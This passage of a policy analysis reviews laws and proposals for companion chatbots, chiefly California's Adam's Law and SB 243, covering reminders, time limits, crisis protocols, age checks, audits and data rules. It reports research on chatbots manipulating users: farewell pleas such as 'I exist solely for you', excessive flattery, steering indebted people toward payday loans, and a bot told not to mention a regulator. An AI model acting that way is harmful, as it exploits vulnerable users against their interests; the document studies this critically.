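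Frequent reminders that a chatbot isn't human might also do harm. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. Reminding someone who has nobody else to confide in may cause them considerable pain without telling them anything new. They would like researchers to find out when reminders help before legislators require more of them.

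Their argument is plausible, but most of the support for it is indirect. People have grieved when a companion changed or disappeared, but a reminder every three hours doesn't take the companion away. Some users may also need the reminder most when they least want to see it, for example if they have begun to believe that a character is a trapped person who needs rescuing. Researchers could settle much of this with a trial that gives long-term users either repeated pop-ups or a permanent label, then asks both groups about their distress and beliefs a month later. JCOTS recommends a label that stays visible throughout the conversation. That seems the safer choice for now, since it gives users the same information without interrupting them while they are confiding something.

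### Break reminders and time limits

SB 243 requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. The December 2025 draft of China's rules on human-like AI services set the interval at two hours for all users, and JCOTS proposes the same interval for Virginia.

Reminders every three hours miss most of the use that worries researchers. Someone who talks to a character for two hours and fifty minutes every night, or almost 20 hours a week, would never see one. In the trials that linked personal conversations to attachment or changed preferences, people talked for five or ten minutes a day.

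People may also stop noticing the reminders. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which people paid less and less attention to repeated warnings, although changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline. In another experiment they cite, people disregarded far fewer warnings that appeared at a quiet moment than ones that interrupted a task. A reminder might therefore work better at a natural pause in the conversation than after a fixed three hours. None of this research concerned companion chatbots, so the effect of a break reminder on a devoted user is still largely unknown.

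Adam's Law replaces the reminder for children with stricter default limits. According to the text of the law published by CalMatters (2026), a child will be able to chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent will be able to change these limits. The operator will also have to turn off push notifications by default, which removes one way chatbots bring people back.

A time limit doesn't depend on a child's willingness to stop, so it should reduce use of any one app more than a reminder does. But it covers only one operator's chatbots, so a 14-year-old with accounts at three companies could chat for six hours a day without breaking any limit. The limits also contain no exception for a child in distress, so an operator will have to make sure its timer doesn't cut off a conversation about suicide with only a message to come back tomorrow.

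Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and removes SB 243's special protections for minors, but the duties that replace them don't start until 1 July. Children in California may therefore have neither set of protections for six months, unless operators keep the old reminders voluntarily.

### Crisis protocols

Under SB 243, an operator may not run a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the details. This duty covers adults as well as children. New York requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts. The Chinese draft went further and required a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly mentioned suicide.

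From July 2027, California's operators will also have to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The number will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users are in danger, that the software has become better at detecting danger, or that it has started responding to harmless text such as song lyrics. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, so his conversations would look like that many successes by this measure. The law does not require operators to report whether users called the helpline or what the chatbot wrote after recommending it.

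Adam's Law will require an operator that decides a child is in credible and imminent danger to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, or do both. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the law lets them offer the crisis line instead. An operator should not notify a parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm, and if it does notify one, it must tell the child. Once an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years, which will give families in later lawsuits a better chance of seeing what the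 chatbot wrote.

The choice between alerting a parent and showing a link to a helpline makes sense because detection is unreliable. Suppose an operator has a million child users, of whom 1,000 are in imminent danger. Its software catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, about 5,000 children. Only about 15% of the alerts would then concern a child in danger. An unnecessary helpline link does a child little harm, but an unnecessary message to a parent could start a frightening argument at home and teach the child not to confide in anyone. However, a child in danger may ignore the link when a parent could have helped.

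Some evidence, such as OpenAI's scores for successive versions of GPT-5, suggests that operators can improve what their chatbots write in a crisis. But researchers would need to know what happened to people after the referral to find out whether protocols save lives, and neither California's reports nor OpenAI's tests cover that.

### Age checks

Most of SB 243's protections for children apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives operators some reason not to find out. Adam's Law removes that advantage by requiring operators either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that chooses the second option must leave the default limits on, including the two-hour limit, for any user it doesn't actually know to be an adult. Few companies that sell companionship to adults are likely to choose that option.

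Apps will learn users' age ranges mainly from the phone. Another California law requires operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account and to give apps an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. An app has to request the bracket when someone downloads and opens it, and its operator then counts as knowing the user's age range, without collecting a passport or a photograph. But the bracket is only as accurate as the age entered on the phone, so a child who set up the phone alone, or borrows a parent's, may still appear to be an adult.

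Checking age is harder on websites because a browser may not provide an age signal. Eichen and Leong explain that chatbot operators will then have to meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law, for which the attorney general proposed regulations in May 2026. The draft allows facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else, but it doesn't allow operators to rely on a box in which users state their age. As a result, the rules could be stricter for a teenager who opens a chatbot in a browser than for one who uses the same company's app. Colorado's 2026 law requires any publicly available conversational AI service to estimate users' ages, and its draft regulations would accept largely the same methods.

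Facial analysis can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, because its age estimates are often wrong by a few years. An operator can ask anyone who looks younger than 25 for more proof of age, but many adults will then have to show identification to use an ordinary chatbot. Any age threshold will let in some children or inconvenience some adults.

### Bans on manipulative design

Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a long list of chatbot behaviors toward children. The list includes discouraging a child from taking a break, suggesting that the child needs to return often, simulating romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, presenting a purchase as necessary to maintain the relationship, and giving excessive praise. Several of these behaviors match tactics that De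 Freitas and his co-authors found in chatbots' replies to goodbyes.

A chatbot that told a 15-year-old "I exist solely for you, remember?" would probably break these rules. "I want to say one more thing" is a harder case, since the operator could argue that the chatbot was only continuing the conversation. A ban that catches only obvious pleading would therefore miss the most effective tactic in the farewell experiments. The Chinese draft took a simpler approach, requiring the chatbot to stop when a user asked to leave, whether by pressing a button or saying so.

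Adults have fewer specific protections. Article 5 of the AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's decisions, even if the company did not intend that effect. It also bans exploiting a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A plea that keeps somebody in an app for an extra minute almost certainly falls short of that threshold. An assistant that steers people in serious financial trouble towards payday loans, as most models did in Wu and colleagues' test, is much more likely to qualify.

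The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would deal with dark patterns and addictive design in consumer products generally. It consulted the public in 2025 and planned to publish a proposal in the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act is unlikely to bind operators for some time.

No study has compared chatbots before and after such a ban, but the wellness app Flourish used no manipulative farewells, which is good evidence that operators can comply. Regulators could check compliance cheaply by repeating the audit of goodbyes with accounts registered to children. Flattery will be harder to police, because the law prohibits praise that is "disproportionate to the context", and people may disagree about how much praise a teenager's first poem deserves. A June 2026 draft instead targeted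 chatbots that validated users mainly to increase engagement. Prosecutors would often have needed internal documents to prove that purpose, but they can judge from a transcript whether praise was disproportionate.

Software on the user's side is another possible defence. AI Watchdog, the animated dog that warned people about manipulative messages, is independent of the chatbot it monitors, so the chatbot's operator cannot switch it off or soften its warnings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose its detection model from nine models with freely available weights. They hope it can eventually run on the user's device, which would avoid sending private conversations to another company.

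Even with the most effective warnings, people in the experiment followed more than half of the recommendations that contained dark patterns. People who trusted AI more followed more of the recommendations, although the correlation was weak (0.22), and they reported less awareness of manipulation. They are probably also the least likely to install a watchdog. The experiment covered only practical tasks, so it does not show whether people would welcome a watchdog's comments on messages from a chatbot they consider a romantic partner.

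A monitor's mistakes could become a problem outside the laboratory. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which a faulty fact-checking monitor led people away from accurate information. If a monitor flagged every kind word, users would soon ignore it or learn to distrust good advice.

### Limits on data and advertising

Adam's Law will bar operators from selling the personal information they collect from children through a companion chatbot. They may use it only when necessary to provide the service, protect users' safety, or comply with the law and defend legal claims. Training a new model on a child's chats seems hard to justify on these grounds, though an operator might argue that training helps maintain the product.

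An operator may show a child an advertisement that fits the current session, based on the child's age, rough location, device and stated interest in a product. It may not use personal information from the chat to target advertising, or build a profile from the permitted information. For example, it may show an advertisement for running shoes to a 16-year-old who asks about them, but if the teenager mentions being bullied about weight, it may not use that to choose an advertisement for diet pills. Every advertisement needs a clear label.

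The ban on unlawful advertising in a chatbot's replies does not apply to recommendations that the user explicitly requests. Without this exception, a chatbot could not answer a question about which calculator to buy. But the exception may also let operators favour a sponsor in a requested answer. It will matter whether a paid recommendation still counts as an advertisement that needs a label, although labels did little to weaken persuasion in the e-book experiment.

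By default, a chatbot also may not use a child's earlier conversations in later ones. The June draft was stricter in one respect. It would have required operators to delete children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. The final law restricts the chatbot's memory but lets the operator keep logs. For users aged 16 and 17, an operator may store conversations that the user can choose to continue, as long as it doesn't use them to build a lasting profile.

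Adults in California gained less protection in 2026. Newsom vetoed a bill that would have banned businesses from selling sensitive personal information to third parties or sharing it with them, according to Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026). He signed another that lets people have companies delete data about them that came from other sources, as well as data they supplied themselves. That might help someone whose friend has discussed them with a chatbot, but only if they know about the conversation. In Europe, general data protection law covers adults too, and Italy's regulator used it to fine the company behind Replika.

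### Risk assessments and outside audits

Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot to children, an operator will have to assess the risks, record how it tested for them, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. An independent auditor will later check whether the operator has followed the law. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the operator and must sign the results under penalty of perjury. The operator may not make payment depend on the findings.

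Existing chatbots do not need their first audit until January 2029, 18 months after the main duties begin. Further audits follow every two years, or sooner if a major change increases the risk. The operator sends a summary to the attorney general, who can demand the full report if there is cause, and publishes a shorter summary. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the June draft, which required annual audits, gave the attorney general every report, and let qualified researchers study anonymised results. That draft also set penalties of up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

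Business groups had pushed for changes. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that called an earlier version "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless legislators amended it (CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026)). Another group argued that the June draft would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. This concern is reasonable because an audit takes a much larger share of a five-person company's income than of OpenAI's. But a small companion app can harm its users as badly as a large one, and Adam's Law reduces the burden by letting an operator cover several similar chatbots with one assessment or audit.

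An audit can show whether a company has the controls it describes, which nobody outside can check today. It is less able to show whether children are better off. An operator could have excellent records, a tested parental dashboard and a prompt crisis protocol, and still have many lonely 13-year-olds who use their full two hours every day. Auditors will see evidence of how well the operator's measures worked in tests, but the law does not require the operator to follow real children over time. JCOTS recommends that Virginia collect reports of incidents and complaints and review the findings after a year, which would give legislators a better chance of finding out if a measure had failed.

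### Federal inquiries and bills

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how they test companion chatbots for safety and limit harm to children. More than a year later, the agency does not appear to have published any findings. The FTC can use this kind of inquiry to gather information without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the lack of published findings does not show that the companies did well.

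The FTC opened a separate investigation in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that in October the agency demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about possible violations of consumer protection law. It demanded documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards.

States have meanwhile used laws that predate chatbots. Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies in May 2026 over a character called Emilie that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. Texas has been investigating whether Meta and Character.ai misled people by marketing chatbots as mental health support. States can pursue these cases without a new definition of a companion, because practising medicine without a licence and misleading consumers are already illegal.

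Congress has not passed a chatbot law. JCOTS described four main proposals in August 2026:

| Bill | Main provisions | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Bans minors from AI companions and requires age verification | Introduced |
| SAFE BOTs Act | Requires disclosure, crisis policies and three-hour break reminders for minors | Introduced |
| CHATBOT Act | Bans advertising that implies a chatbot has a professional licence | Introduced |
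| KIDS Act | Covers many online services, with disclosure, crisis resources and break reminders for chatbots | Passed by the House |

The SAFE BOTs Act would also block states from legislating on the same matters. If it replaced Adam's Law, children in California would go from a two-hour daily limit back to a reminder after three hours. The bill does include a four-year government study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, which none of the others has.

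### What reaches three different products

The table shows how the main duties would apply, once Adam's Law is fully in force, to a companion app with romantic characters, a general assistant such as Meta AI in WhatsApp, and a large retailer's shopping bot.

| Measure | Companion app | Assistant in a messaging app | Shopping bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI | New York and the EU; California for children, and for adults who might be misled | The EU; probably California; New York is uncertain | The EU; California if the retailer is large enough |
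| Crisis protocol | California and New York | Probably California; New York is uncertain | None of these laws |
| Age checks | California and Colorado | Probably both | Possibly Colorado |
| Detailed ban on emotional pressure | California, for children | Probably California, for children | None of these laws |
| Outside audit | California, if children may use it | Probably California, if children may use it | None of these laws |

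The companion app's operator could avoid most of the duties in Adam's Law by excluding minors, but would then have to check users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. Adult users would still have the crisis protocol and New York's reminders, but California law would not prohibit a character from begging them to stay.

A messaging assistant is harder to classify. It can talk about loneliness as well as recipes, and if it remembers users, it seems to fit the definition in California's SB 243. Its operator might argue that it is a productivity tool, but the law exempts only bots used solely for exempt purposes. The operator has a better argument in New York, where the law applies only to chatbots designed to simulate a relationship. An assistant that never asks unprompted questions about feelings would fall outside it. The same intimate conversation could therefore require a reminder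 on one chatbot but not on another.

These laws mostly don't apply to the shopping bot. In California it is probably exempt as a customer service bot, though a retailer would weaken that claim by giving it a personality and letting it chat about users' problems. Another California law, AB 1609, requires businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to disclose that a customer is talking to a chatbot, display their customer service number clearly, and let customers ask for a human during business hours. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or arrange an appointment within one business day. These requirements directly address support bots that wear customers down. They might also have helped the locked-out WhatsApp users whose bot had instructions not to mention a regulator, if people who use a free app count as customers.

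None of this prevents the shopping bot from recommending a flight that costs twice as much because the airline pays a commission. General consumer law has to cover that. EU law already prohibits traders from hiding paid rankings in search results, and a chatbot's short list closely resembles a search result. It is less clear how such a rule would apply to a chatbot that lists products in a fair order but describes the sponsored one more warmly. The best-documented commercial manipulation by chatbots therefore has the least specific regulation, probably because it has caused financial losses rather than deaths.

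### Free speech, privacy and loss of support

American companies may challenge these laws under the First Amendment by arguing that a chatbot's replies are protected speech and that users have a right to receive them. Courts have not settled this, although in Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies the judge was not prepared, at an early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. JCOTS recommends regulating design features instead of content, and some of California's rules do so. A time limit or a default that turns off notifications applies regardless of what the chatbot writes. The bans on flattery and on claims of consciousness are more open to challenge because enforcing them requires judging what the chatbot says.

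The risk assessments in Adam's Law may also be open to constitutional challenge. A federal appeals court found similar assessments unconstitutional in an earlier California law on children's online services, and legislators left them out when they replaced that law in 2026. Defenders of Adam's Law can argue that operators must assess harm from a product they designed, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm, and not the opinions of other people on their platforms. A court might accept that distinction, but operators can cite the earlier ruling against it.

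The privacy objection to age checks is that everyone must give up information to protect some users. The danger is greater with chatbots than with most products, since an identity document could connect a real name to years of private chats. Character.ai's planned bankruptcy sale, which still needs a judge's approval, would pass adult users' chats to a company they never chose. The age signal from a phone largely meets this objection, because the operator receives only an age bracket. Facial scans and identity documents don't, unless a separate company does the check and deletes the material immediately. It would make sense for regulators to prefer the least intrusive method that works, even if a few more teenagers get through.

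The hardest objection is that restrictions could take away support that users get from chatbots. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, AB 1064, in 2025 over concern that its broad restrictions could amount to a total ban on chatbots for minors. Adam's Law allows minors to use chatbots, and it expressly lets chatbots give children suitable information about abuse, neglect or bullying. OpenAI, which the Raine family is suing, supported the law.

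The law could still reduce access indirectly. An operator that excludes children avoids the risk assessments, parental controls and audits, so exclusion may be the cheapest way to comply. The law also prohibits chatbots from trying to treat a child's mental health unless they are designed for that and regulated as medical devices. This could keep teenagers from using carefully designed wellness apps as well as unsafe companion apps.

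Supporters can reply that the law still lets general assistants give children advice, and that there is little evidence that relationships with characters help them. But legislators have no measurements of what happens to children who lose such a relationship, and California's reports will not provide any. A requirement to offer departing users a gradual reduction in use and a list of people to contact would cost operators little, and would help most if the critics are right.
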